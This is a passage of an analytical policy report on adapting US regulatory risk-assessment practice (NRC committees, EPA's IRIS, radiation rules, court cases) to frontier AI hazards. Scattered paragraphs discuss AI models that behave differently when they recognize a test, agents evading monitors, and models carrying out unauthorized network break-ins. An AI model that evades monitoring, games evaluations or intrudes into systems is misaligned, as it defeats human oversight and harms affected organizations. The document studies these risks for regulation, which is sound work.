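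At the department's request, a committee of the National Research Council reviewed the work. Its 2008 report advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it. The committee objected mainly that DHS had treated terrorists' choices as random events, like earthquakes. Terrorists watch which targets the government defends and look for undefended ones. The committee therefore thought the probability of a terrorist's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input." It suggested three kinds of models for calculating what attackers would do to achieve their goals. In one, the government invests in defenses, the attackers see the investment and respond, and the government reacts to the attack using whatever its investment has provided.

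The committee found other faults that an AI assessor could easily repeat. DHS reported only relative scores, so officials could see which pathogen ranked higher but not how large any risk was. Its disease model needed data that nobody had. DHS also calculated the effect of repeated attacks as if nothing would change after the first one.

Parnell and colleagues, all members of the committee, also argued that the DHS method would have underestimated the risk of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of airplanes as weapons, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker than the main one, because any single plot is improbable when thousands are possible, and an assessor can add up their risks. The more serious error is to leave the probabilities of the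 other plots unchanged when the government protects against one.

DHS (2008) disputed much of a draft of the report. Its intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' goals when they gave their probabilities, and DHS cited experts who considered event trees reasonable for terrorism. A simpler analysis that DHS had run in parallel confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the rankings. DHS also argued that some of the committee's models assumed that terrorists always know which choice will do the most damage, when even the US government can't always predict that. An assessor would need to know what terrorists *believe* would happen.

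Both sides were partly right. Analysts can build an attacker's intentions into a probability, but that probability applies only to the defenses in place when they estimated it. To find out how much a new defense would help, they have to estimate the probability again.

The same problem arises with AI misuse, as an invented example shows. Of 100 attackers, 80 use a closed model, and half of their attacks succeed. The other 20 use a weaker open-weight model, and 30 percent of theirs succeed. The closed model's developer then improves its filters so that only 10 percent of attacks with it succeed:

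Before: 80 × 50% + 20 × 30% = 46 successful attacks

After, if nobody switches models: 80 × 10% + 20 × 30% = 14

After, if everyone uses the open-weight model: 100 × 30% = 30

With fixed probabilities, the filters appear to prevent 32 attacks, but they prevent only 16 if the attackers adapt. The true number is probably in between because some attackers won't know which option is best for them, as DHS argued about terrorists. An agency that wanted to require such filters would need this calculation to show how much its rule would reduce the risk.

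Assessors can partly observe these choices instead of guessing them. They could give a team of testers a goal and a budget, let the team choose any available model, then strengthen one model's safeguards and see whether the testers switch. Testers may not choose as criminals would, but their choices would be better evidence than a share that an expert fixed in advance.

The committee's criticism also applies when the adversary is the model. A monitor that catches 99 percent of an agent's careless mistakes may catch far fewer deliberate attempts to evade it. An event tree for loss of control should therefore use a failure rate from tests in which a capable model tries to get past the monitor.

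### Why there is no single federal standard

The 1983 committee recommended uniform guidelines for federal risk assessment. In 2006 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) went further and proposed a bulletin of technical standards for risk assessments across the government. OMB asked the National Research Council to review the bulletin, and in 2007 the Council's committee called it fundamentally flawed and recommended that OMB withdraw it.

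The committee supported the aim of making assessments better and more objective. But it objected that the bulletin's definition of risk assessment conflicted with established usage, and it doubted that one set of technical standards could suit such different agencies. It advised OMB to set general principles and let each agency write its own technical guidance.

The methods in this section support that advice. A rule about how many rats to test is useless for a rocket, and component failure rates are no help with an insect. An AI assessor is therefore free to use a different method for each hazard, provided that each one fits the evidence:

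| AI hazard | Best method | Why it fits | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | A model of adaptive attackers, with expert estimates | Attacks are too rare to count, and attackers can change pathogens or AI models | How many people would try, and how many would die |
| Cyber misuse | A model of adaptive attackers, with test results and crime data | Testers can measure success per dollar, and attacks are common enough to check some estimates | The damage from an attack unlike any before it |
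| Loss of control | An event tree for the developer's safeguards, plus species-style approval before anyone publishes weights | Developers can test safeguards separately, but nobody can recall published weights | Whether a model would find a path outside the tree, and what it would do next |
| Cumulative harm to users | The original four steps, with hours of use as the dose | The person who receives the dose is the one who may be harmed | Whether results for one chatbot apply to the next version |

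## Preparing the record: default assumptions, data and time

All of these methods require some assumptions, and those assumptions can decide the result. Two analysts with the same test scores could reach opposite conclusions about a model because one assumes an untested ability is absent and the other assumes it is present. The National Research Council's 1983 committee had seen agencies argue over similar assumptions one chemical at a time. Its main remedy was for agencies to choose their assumptions in writing before anyone knew which product they would affect.

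### Choosing before the case arises

The committee used the term *inference options* for the different ways of bridging a gap in evidence, such as the five curves that fit the same mouse data. An *inference guideline* selects one option in advance as the default, which assessors use unless scientific evidence about the particular case justifies another.

A default therefore puts the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to depart from it, as the National Research Council explained in 1994. In its guidelines, for example, EPA told assessors to estimate cancer risk at low doses with one curve-fitting procedure, "in the absence of adequate information to the contrary." A company that believed its chemical was harmless below some threshold could argue for a different curve, but it had to provide the evidence.

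The National Research Council's 1983 committee wanted agencies to adopt the guidelines as established procedures rather than formal regulations. Agencies can amend procedures more easily than regulations, but an agency that ignored its procedures would give opponents grounds for an appeal. This approach would suit AI, because a regulation about test methods could become obsolete soon after it took effect.

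The committee also wanted agencies to publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate a substance. The assessment would separate the science from the policy choices and explain each inference option the agency had used. Important decisions not to regulate would need one too. An independent panel would review the assessment before the agency proposed a rule, since agencies are less receptive to criticism once they have announced a plan. The agency could reject the panel's advice, and in an emergency it could act first and submit its assessment afterward.

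The committee asked Congress to create a permanent Board on Risk Assessment Methods to keep the guidelines current. The board would draft guidelines, revise them as the science changed and study how they worked in practice, but it would not review individual chemicals. Committee members disagreed about what the board should do when scientists had no consensus, a question that a board on AI methods would face constantly. Some thought it should still recommend the option with the most support. Others thought this would make a subjective judgment look like science.

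The committee rejected proposals to move risk assessment into a separate agency. It found no clear advantage in any of the arrangements it studied, and it wanted assessors to be able to talk to the officials who would use their estimates. Where two agencies were likely to regulate the same substance, the committee preferred a joint assessment by scientists from both, like the one federal scientists carried out on formaldehyde in 1980. A joint assessment would also suit a frontier model, whose hazards could concern several agencies.

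### Five defaults for AI

The committee advised starting with cancer because assessors had the most experience with it. For AI, the natural place to start is computer intrusion. An assessor would need a default for at least five recurring gaps:

| Gap in the evidence | Cautious option | Permissive option |
|---|---|---|
| How much effort to spend drawing out an ability | Raise the budget until scores level off, using the best available tools | Use an ordinary user's budget and tools |
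| How to read a null result | Assume the largest effect that the data allow | Assume no effect |
| What to do when a model recognizes a test | Calculate the rate of bad behavior with and without those runs, and use the higher one | Count every run equally |
| Which baseline to use | What people could do at a fixed date, such as the end of 2023 | What people can do today, including with rival models |
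| How far a finding extends to later models | To every model at least as capable, until someone shows otherwise | Only to the version tested |

**Effort.** A sensible default is to match the testing budget to the attacker's budget in the scenario. This limits under-elicitation, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also warns about. The ransomware gang in SaferAI's model has about $1 million, so a test that stops at $50 gives little evidence of what the gang could do. Testers should continue until the score levels off or the cost exceeds what the attacker could pay. If their own money runs out first, they should report the result as a minimum.

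**Null results.** The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models did not rule out a gain of up to 7 percentage points from AI. Under the cautious option, an assessor would assume that AI adds 7 points, and under the permissive option, that it adds nothing. A better default is to count a null result as evidence only against effects that the study could probably have detected. The trial was too small to detect a doubling of the odds reliably, so it is poor evidence against a doubling. It is much better evidence against the 10-point gain in GovAI's scenario.

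**Test recognition.** Suppose a model recognizes the test in 600 of 1,000 runs and misbehaves in 2 of those. In the other 400 runs it misbehaves 8 times:

All runs: 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%

Runs without recognition: 8 ÷ 400 = 2%

The cautious option uses the higher rate, 2 percent, because a model's recognition that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. If the model recognizes nearly every test, or recognizes tests without showing it in its reasoning, the calculation fails and the assessor needs data from ordinary use.

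A baseline fixed at one date suits a finding about frontier models as a group because it prevents risk creep. Present conditions are a better baseline for the narrower question of how much harm a restriction on one model would prevent.

**Later models.** Newer models usually keep the abilities of older ones, so if one model can break into a network, assessors can reasonably assume that successors scoring at least as well on the same tests can too. Misbehavior is less predictable, as the conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol showed, so testers should measure it anew in each model. They should also retest for any abilities that an earlier model lacked.

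Each cautious option looks reasonable by itself, but the effects multiply. If all five tripled the estimate:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

Five cautious default assumptions could raise a risk estimate from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 400 without any new evidence. That would move the estimate from far below OSHA's benchmark of about 1 in 1,000 to well above it. Five permissive assumptions could hide a large risk just as easily, which is why people fight over defaults.

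### A straight line down to zero

The longest of these fights concerns radiation. Since the 1950s, regulators have relied on the *linear no-threshold* model, which assumes that any dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, in proportion to its size. To see how much depends on this, suppose that a dose of 100 units gives fatal cancer to 1 person in 200, and that 10 million people each receive 1 unit:

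With a straight line: 10 million × (1/200 ÷ 100) = 500 deaths

With a threshold above 1 unit: no deaths

Researchers could hardly settle the matter by counting deaths. If a fifth of those people die of cancer anyway, the 500 extra deaths would be too few to notice among 2 million others.

US nuclear regulators paired the model with a rule that operators must keep exposures "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal dose limits. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both. He claimed in the order that they "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results," such as requiring plants to protect people from radiation below natural levels, according to the American Institute of Physics.

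*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, the essay comparing AI with toxic substances, treats this as a president telling a regulator to change its assumptions to get a desired policy. It notes that the order cited no evidence and that in 2021 the commission had rejected petitions to abandon the model. But the essay overstates the order by describing it as an instruction to adopt fixed radiation limits. The text quoted by the law firm Pillsbury tells the commission only to "specifically consider" them.

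The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered in July 2026 with a proposal to keep the existing dose limits and replace ALARA, announced in *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026). The commission would also keep the linear model but apply it more narrowly, according to *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Union of Concerned Scientists criticizes the proposal in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, but acknowledges that the commission confirmed the science behind the model.

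So the assumption about cancer largely survived, and the main change is to what operators must do about it. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a second rule on top of a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, according to Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). He may be right that ALARA costs more than it is worth. But if the linear model is correct, exposures below the limit still cause some cancers. Dropping ALARA means accepting those cancers, and the commission should defend that as a decision about costs and benefits without presenting it as a discovery about radiation.

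### The dispute over EPA's chemical assessments

EPA created the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) in 1985 to make its judgments about toxic chemicals more consistent. IRIS came to handle the first two steps, hazard identification and dose-response, while the offices that write regulations usually did the other two. ProPublica reports that IRIS produced more than 500 assessments, which states and other countries also use. It also reports that EPA kept the program separate from the regulatory offices to protect it from industry influence.

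In April 2026 EPA's deputy administrator ended that division of labor by assigning all four steps to the regulatory offices (Fotouhi 2026, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*). He also told those offices to review past decisions that had used IRIS values, and announced a disclaimer for the program's website.

Fotouhi's main scientific complaint is that IRIS stacked cautious assumptions. His example is ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals need to sterilize equipment. Critics say IRIS set its toxicity value at least 10,000 times below the level that occurs naturally in the human body. However, Fotouhi quantifies the effect of only two assumptions, the choice of dose-response model and the use of a statistical upper limit, which together lowered the value by a factor of up to five. Reversing both would still leave it about 2,000 times below the natural level, so his figures don't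 show that stacking explains most of the gap.

Fotouhi also argues that these assumptions involve policy, so the office that applies a statute should choose assumptions that fit that statute. The 1983 committee had heard a similar argument against uniform guidelines and called it a misunderstanding. It replied that two agencies can share one estimate of a chemical's risk and still regulate differently because their laws have different aims. The committee was right about how much harm a given dose causes, since that doesn't change with the statute. Fotouhi has a stronger case about which group of people to assess, because a law may tell an office to protect a particular group.

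Critics object to who now makes the choices. The environmental group EDF complains in *"Sound Science" and dropping IRIS raise serious health risks* that EPA is removing a barrier between science and policy. ProPublica notes that Fotouhi used to represent Medline, a company that uses ethylene oxide. EPA answered that he has complied with his ethics obligations and that any change to a permit or standard must still go through a public process. Goldhaber is more sympathetic in *Adios, IRIS*. She thinks the offices may gain flexibility and more current science, but warns that they could bring back the inconsistency that led EPA to create IRIS.

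The 1983 committee doesn't settle this argument. It recommended against moving assessment out of the regulatory agencies, and it found no proof that separating assessors from policymakers within an agency kept politics out. But it expected uniform guidelines and outside reviewers to keep politics out. If every office picks its own assumptions, reviewers have no common standard for judging the assessments.

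### When to revise a cautious default

Regulators shouldn't keep a default just because it is cautious. The 1983 committee expected regular revisions as knowledge improved. Overestimating a risk can also do harm, for example to patients who need sterile instruments or to a hospital that can't get an AI model to find the flaws in its network. Caution sometimes delayed protection, too. Fotouhi adds that regulatory offices sometimes spent so long reconciling IRIS values with their own statutes that new standards came late.

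IRIS also had critics with no stake in the chemical industry. ProPublica says that more than a decade ago the National Academies criticized the organization, length and clarity of IRIS's reviews, though a later report found "significant progress."

EPA's handling of formaldehyde is easier to defend than the memo, which casts doubt on hundreds of assessments at once and examines almost none of them. In December 2025, EPA proposed to stop using the IRIS values for formaldehyde and to base its limit for short-term inhalation on irritation instead. According to Mondaq's *EPA Seeks Public Comment on Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA*, EPA cited two federal advisory committees that had questioned whether the values met the law's scientific standards. The National Law Review reported that the public had until February 2, 2026 to comment. Whether or not EPA is right, anyone can check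 its reasons against what the committees wrote.

An agency worried about stacking can use the most likely value at every step and add a single safety margin at the end, where everyone can see its size. This is better than switching to permissive defaults. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires such a margin to cover under-elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. They find that developers often leave it out.

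### Control of the defaults

The essay on forever chemicals concludes from the radiation and IRIS disputes that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions." It predicts that AI companies will gain that control, because they know their systems best, unless public-interest groups learn to contest the methods. It also warns that when a developer declares a model fit for release, outsiders often can't tell whether the choice of test predetermined that conclusion.

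How much the default assumptions control the conclusion depends on the evidence. In the epidemic calculation, reasonable choices about two inputs moved the result from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150, so whoever made those choices controlled the conclusion. By 1987 OSHA's estimate for benzene was so high that its choice of curve hardly mattered. Computer intrusion is closer to benzene, because break-ins at real organizations have happened whatever defaults are chosen, although defaults still determine the estimate of how often they will happen.

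The essay also presents a more radical objection from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. He called risk assessment "massive overcomplication and overabstraction" and thought it tried to be precise about things that can't be made precise. In his view, the demand for better numbers could become a permanent excuse for not acting on harms that people were already experiencing, while the political fight continued in technical language that most of them couldn't follow.

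The benzene case gives him some support, since workers waited seven years while OSHA built a new record for the same limit. But OSHA lost in 1980 partly because it refused to use the industry's estimate, and a rough estimate in 1978 might have prevented that delay.

Nader's objection applies best to harms that people can already document. An agency doesn't need a forecast of epidemics before it deals with AI agents that have broken into real companies. The 1983 committee partly agreed with him, writing that a lack of guidelines was no excuse for failing to regulate. But nobody has the direct experience that Nader wanted regulators to trust when a catastrophe hasn't happened yet, so regulators have to either estimate the risk or guess at it.

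### What developers know

Defaults matter most where data are missing, and for closed models the developers hold most of the data. Developers could suppress those data, as DuPont did with its evidence on forever chemicals, according to the essay. Around 1961, DuPont toxicologists realized that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company later found links to birth defects and prostate cancer. Public research took decades to catch up.

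The federal government currently depends on developers' consent for the data it needs to assess frontier models. This voluntary arrangement works least well with developers who want to avoid scrutiny. In August 2024 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That access lets testers measure what a model can do, but they would also need the developers' usage records to estimate exposure.

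Access also varies in depth. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies which found that testers who see only a model's outputs miss some risks. Testers may need the model's training data or access to its internal workings to interpret its behavior reliably, but developers are reluctant to share either because they fear theft.

Fotouhi notes that EPA's pesticide program can do full risk assessments because its regulations require the data. No federal rule requires the developer of a frontier model to submit comparable data before release. An agency with subpoena power might obtain the logs of one break-in, but it would need regular reports to learn how often AI agents misbehave in ordinary use. The section on judicial review covers which statutes could support a demand for either the logs or the reports.

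A cautious default can draw out some of this information without a subpoena. Suppose an agency assumes that a model's safeguards stop none of the attacks that testers have shown to be possible, unless the developer proves otherwise. A developer whose filters stop 95 percent of those attacks then has a strong reason to hand over its logs. But *Benzene* leaves the burden of proof with the agency, so the agency would need reputable scientific support for the assumption.

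Some of the evidence, such as the transcript of a model explaining a step in making a weapon, would be too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. The 1983 committee wanted assessments open to the public and wanted reviewers to see all the agency's data. For AI, an agency could publish its reasoning and results and let only the review panel read the sensitive transcripts.

### Developers as judges of their own models

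A developer that assesses its own model usually also decides whether the risk is acceptable. The 1983 committee let agencies combine these two roles as long as they kept the reasoning for each separate. It is harder to justify this for companies. An agency has to publish a record, answer comments and defend itself in court. A developer can keep its reasoning private and, unlike an agency, earns money if it decides the risk is acceptable. ProPublica cites studies of chemicals that found industry-funded research tends to favor the sponsor's products.

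Hiring an outside assessor doesn't always make an assessment independent. According to research that Ziosi and colleagues review, in many early audits of AI systems the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and set its scope, and sometimes could block publication of bad results. They list remedies including pooled funding, rotating assignments from a regulator's list and a legal right to publish.

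The 1983 committee's stricter rule for review panels would have excluded anyone who had a substantial interest in the substance, or whose employer did, and anyone who had taken a public position on its risks. For AI, this rule could leave a panel short of members, because few organizations can test frontier models and many of their experts have published opinions about those models. An agency might have to accept some people with known views and choose them to balance a range of views, while still excluding anyone a developer pays.

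Developers' reports are still useful. Anthropic found its models' three break-ins in test records that outsiders couldn't see. It would be better if developers supplied the data and someone else chose the tests and decided how much risk is acceptable. Aviation already works partly this way because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the FAA rather than manufacturers sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

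### Seven years and seven weeks

After the Supreme Court's decision in July 1980, OSHA took a little over seven years to issue a new benzene standard. In an analysis from 2026, Epoch AI found that a leading AI model keeps its lead for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace:

7.2 years × 52 weeks ÷ 7 weeks ≈ 53 changes of leader

The first benzene rule came much faster, about two years after NIOSH asked for a lower limit. But the Court struck it down, and even in two years the lead in frontier AI would change about 15 times.

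The comparison makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because a model doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. People go on using it, and they can keep an open-weight model forever. But evidence about how dangerous the strongest models are does go out of date, and even the laboratory trial of novices began to do so before it ended.

Guidelines would save time because an agency could argue about null results or test recognition once, instead of for every model. A standing review panel would also help, since the agency wouldn't have to recruit one for each case. Small procedural delays would still matter. The 1983 committee complained that federal law required advisory panels to announce meetings at least 15 days in advance, which is a minor delay in a seven-year rulemaking but almost a third of seven weeks.

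### Findings about a class of models

An agency can't finish a separate rulemaking for every leading model, but it could make a finding about a *capability class*, a group of models defined by what they can do. One class might include every general-purpose model that can take over a network like AISI's Zero Energy in at least half of its attempts, using less than $1,000 of computing per attempt. On AISI's results, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would qualify, but GPT-5.6 Sol would not. A model released next year that met the same criteria would join the class without a new rulemaking.

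The record for a class also improves over time, because incidents, trials and measured attack costs from every member would count toward the same finding, much as studies of rubber workers and chemical workers all added to what OSHA knew about benzene. The test doesn't have to rank the strongest models. A test that they all pass can't measure further progress, but it still shows which models belong in the class.

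Developers would have a reason to keep a model just below the line, or to test it with too little effort. The defaults on effort and test recognition would help an agency deal with both. Models with the same capability can pose very different risks, so the agency should base the class on capability but estimate exposure and misbehavior separately. Courts will decide on judicial review how much the models within a class may differ.

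The agency would also have to anticipate advances in downloadable models. If only closed models belong to the class when the agency starts work, downloadable models will probably join them long before it finishes, because they have recently trailed closed models by only months. A rule that binds only the companies running closed models might then reduce the risk too little to satisfy *Benzene*.

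## Judicial review: legal authority and sufficient evidence

If an agency orders a developer to restrict a model, the developer will probably sue. Judges would first ask whether Congress gave the agency power over frontier models, and then whether the evidence supports the agency's finding. Under the laws in force in December 2026, most agencies would lose on the first question, so judges would not reach the evidence.

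### What existing laws reach

The Occupational Safety and Health Act covers employment. Its strictest provision, which Stevens quotes, concerns "toxic materials or harmful physical agents" and protects employees exposed to them regularly throughout their working lives. Software doesn't fit that description. OSHA could probably still write a general standard for warehouses where an AI system directs the forklifts, but it could hardly stop a developer from releasing a model because criminals might use it against a hospital. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Supreme Court blocked a rule that required large employers to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested weekly. The majority reasoned that OSHA may regulate the dangers of work but not those of daily life, and that people can catch the virus anywhere. Computer intrusion also threatens people far beyond their workplaces.

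The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates articles sold for use at home, at school or in recreation. It may issue a safety rule only if a product poses an "unreasonable risk of injury." Whether a chatbot subscription is an article is debatable. Even if it is, the statute limits injury to death, bodily harm and serious or frequent illness, so ransom payments and data theft don't count. The law fits best when a chatbot harms its user's health.

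The Toxic Substances Control Act gives EPA nearly the powers an AI regulator would want. EPA can make a company test its product, and it can restrict the product if the risk is unreasonable. However, the act covers chemical substances, which it defines by molecular identity, and a model's weights have no molecular identity.

Export control is the only one of the four areas of law that has been applied to frontier models. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to send software or technology abroad, for reasons of national security or foreign policy. In January 2025 the department used this power to restrict exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Such a rule is easy to defend in court, because the department doesn't have to find a significant risk and Congress exempted its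 decisions from most of the usual judicial review. But export controls don't stop an American company from offering a model to Americans, and they generally don't cover weights that a developer has already published. Congress has recently concentrated on hardware. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in December to put three measures on AI chips and chipmaking equipment into the annual defense bill.

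An agency that only wants information has more options. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file reports on their conduct without accusing them of anything. It could ask every large developer how many agent runs had internet access and how many ended in an unauthorized intrusion. An agency might also use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial readiness. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on it to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the statute remains. Neither reporting power lets an agency withdraw a model because the reports are alarming.

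### Bills pending in December 2026

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy to measure how likely a system is to cause serious incidents. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. Those that refused could not deploy the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

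Under the bill, the government would not have to find that a system is dangerous before testing it. But the bill doesn't authorize the department to block a system that does badly in testing, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model after receiving an alarming report. The department would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that a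 model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

The Secretary would have to put the finding in writing. If the department had published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary would have to apply them first. This would give some legal force to the advance guidelines that the 1983 committee wanted. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, in an emergency the Secretary could instead issue a provisional 45-day order based on a preliminary determination. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding.

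Two other proposals would set different triggers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in, one of the best-documented AI intrusions, might not count because it began inside an OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic shared with members of Congress, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model.

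| Proposal | What the government must show | What it could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | That the developer and system are covered | Require testing and disclosure before deployment |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict the model for renewable periods |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | Order a slowdown or shutdown |
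| Anthropic's draft | A near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Ask a judge to halt the model |

None of the bipartisan federal proposals had become law by late November, according to *United States*, Tam's guide to frontier AI rules for companies. Hawley introduced his bill in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a member of that committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026). In September Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

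Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most legislation needs, and Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. An agency shouldn't plan on having any of these powers soon.

### Who decides what a statute means

If Congress did pass one of these bills, developers and the government would soon disagree about what it means. For forty years, under the 1984 decision *Chevron*, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reading persuasive. Congress can also give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate,"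 but judges decide how far that discretion goes.

*Loper Bright* did not change how courts review an agency's findings of fact. A court would normally defer to the agency on a factual question, such as whether GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated network in 12 of 12 runs. But whether a particular harm counts as a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act is partly a question of law.

On weapons, the act covers assistance that is "not publicly available," and a developer could argue that anything an open-weight model already explains is public. The government could answer that another clause excludes information only if people can find it in a source "other than a foundation model," so Congress meant the comparison to be with a world without AI. If the developer is right, each new model may add almost nothing to the risk counted under the act, even as the total risk grows. Before 2024 the department's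 reading might have settled the matter, but now a judge would decide which reading is correct.

The word "imminent" is also open to dispute. The act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending." A developer would argue that the disaster has to be close, while the government would argue that only the risk has to be present, even if the disaster might be years away.

An agency that tried to extend an old law to AI would also face *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims an unusual power of great economic and political importance. A power to keep frontier models off the market would very likely qualify.

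### Two standards for the evidence

Once judges find that an agency has authority, they review its record. They review most federal rules under the *arbitrary and capricious* standard, which requires the agency to have considered the important evidence and explained a rational connection between that evidence and its decision. Congress chose the substantial evidence standard, which applied in *Benzene*, for workplace and consumer-product standards and for many rules on toxic substances.

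Courts disagree about whether the substantial evidence standard is stricter than the arbitrary and capricious standard. The Fifth Circuit held in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983) that Congress had chosen substantial evidence because it wanted closer scrutiny. A year later, the D.C. Circuit concluded in an opinion by Antonin Scalia that the two standards require the same factual support. A company challenging a consumer-product rule can sue in the D.C. Circuit or in the circuit where it is based, so it can choose the stricter court. The FRONTIER Act would remove that choice by sending every challenge to the federal trial court in Washington, which would apply the arbitrary and capricious standard.

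### A ban based on 240 rats

*Gulf South* is the best warning for an agency that wants to defend an AI risk estimate in court. In 1982, after a six-year investigation, the CPSC banned urea-formaldehyde foam, an insulation that contractors pumped into the walls of homes and that gave off formaldehyde gas. The Commission estimated that living in a home with the foam for nine years raised a person's cancer risk by up to 51 in a million.

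The estimate combined two sets of data, and the Fifth Circuit rejected both. The exposure data came mainly from measurements in 1,164 homes. Residents of 827 of those homes had complained about the insulation, so the sample couldn't show what an average home was like. The cancer data came from a single experiment in which 103 of 240 rats developed nasal tumors after breathing formaldehyde at an average of 14.3 ppm. The judges wrote that "[t]o make precise estimates, precise data are required," and they thought one small experiment could not support so exact a figure.

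Their objection to the homes is convincing, but their objection to the rats is weaker. They said that 20 more or 20 fewer tumors would have changed the estimate drastically. If risk rises in proportion to dose, as the Commission assumed for low doses, the change would be modest:

20 ÷ 103 ≈ 19%

A much larger uncertainty came from extending the curve down to the average level in insulated homes, 0.08 ppm, about 1/180 of the concentration the rats breathed. The judges called the straight-line assumption controversial but didn't rule on it. An agency therefore can't count on judges to find the most important weakness in an estimate, and should calculate in its own record how much each uncertainty matters.

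The judges handled null results better. Industry pointed to eleven studies of about 10,000 workers that had found no statistically significant increase in cancer. At the Commission's estimated risk, those studies would have produced about half an extra case:

10,000 × 51 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.5

The judges agreed that such studies could hardly detect such a small risk. A developer that relies on a few hundred clean test runs has the same problem.

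The Commission also relied on a finding that the gas irritated people's eyes and lungs. It cited experts who thought that somewhat less than 20 percent of people might react at 0.25 ppm. The judges called this "worth exactly nothing," because that level was about three times the average in insulated homes and the experts hadn't said how severe the reactions would be. They accepted that the complaints reflected a real problem but said the Commission had to predict how likely an injury was, "at least in general terms." The Commission's lawyer had conceded that the ban needed both findings, so the Commission would lose the case if the court rejected either one.

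The judges also held that the Commission had used the wrong procedure. It had acted under its general product law to avoid the longer hearings, with cross-examination, that the Federal Hazardous Substances Act requires, and the judges found that saving time did not justify this. The government didn't seek Supreme Court review, but CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted* quotes the Solicitor General as saying that his decision did not reflect disagreement with the ban's merits.

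### What other courts accepted and rejected

Two months after *Gulf South*, the Supreme Court deferred far more to an agency in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). Nuclear regulators had told their licensing boards to assume that permanently buried waste would release no radiation into the environment, though nobody could be certain of that. The Court upheld the assumption because the regulators had discussed the uncertainty openly, used the assumption for a limited purpose and made cautious assumptions elsewhere. It said courts should generally be most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its special expertise.

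The Court reaffirmed that deference in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a planned 88-mile railway in Utah. Opponents complained that the agency approving the railway had not studied the effects of the oil drilling and refining it would encourage. The Court held that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how far its environmental study follows such effects. Both decisions help agencies that must make difficult technical judgments. But both concerned a law that requires agencies to study environmental effects, and neither let an agency restrict a product without finding the degree of risk that Congress had required.

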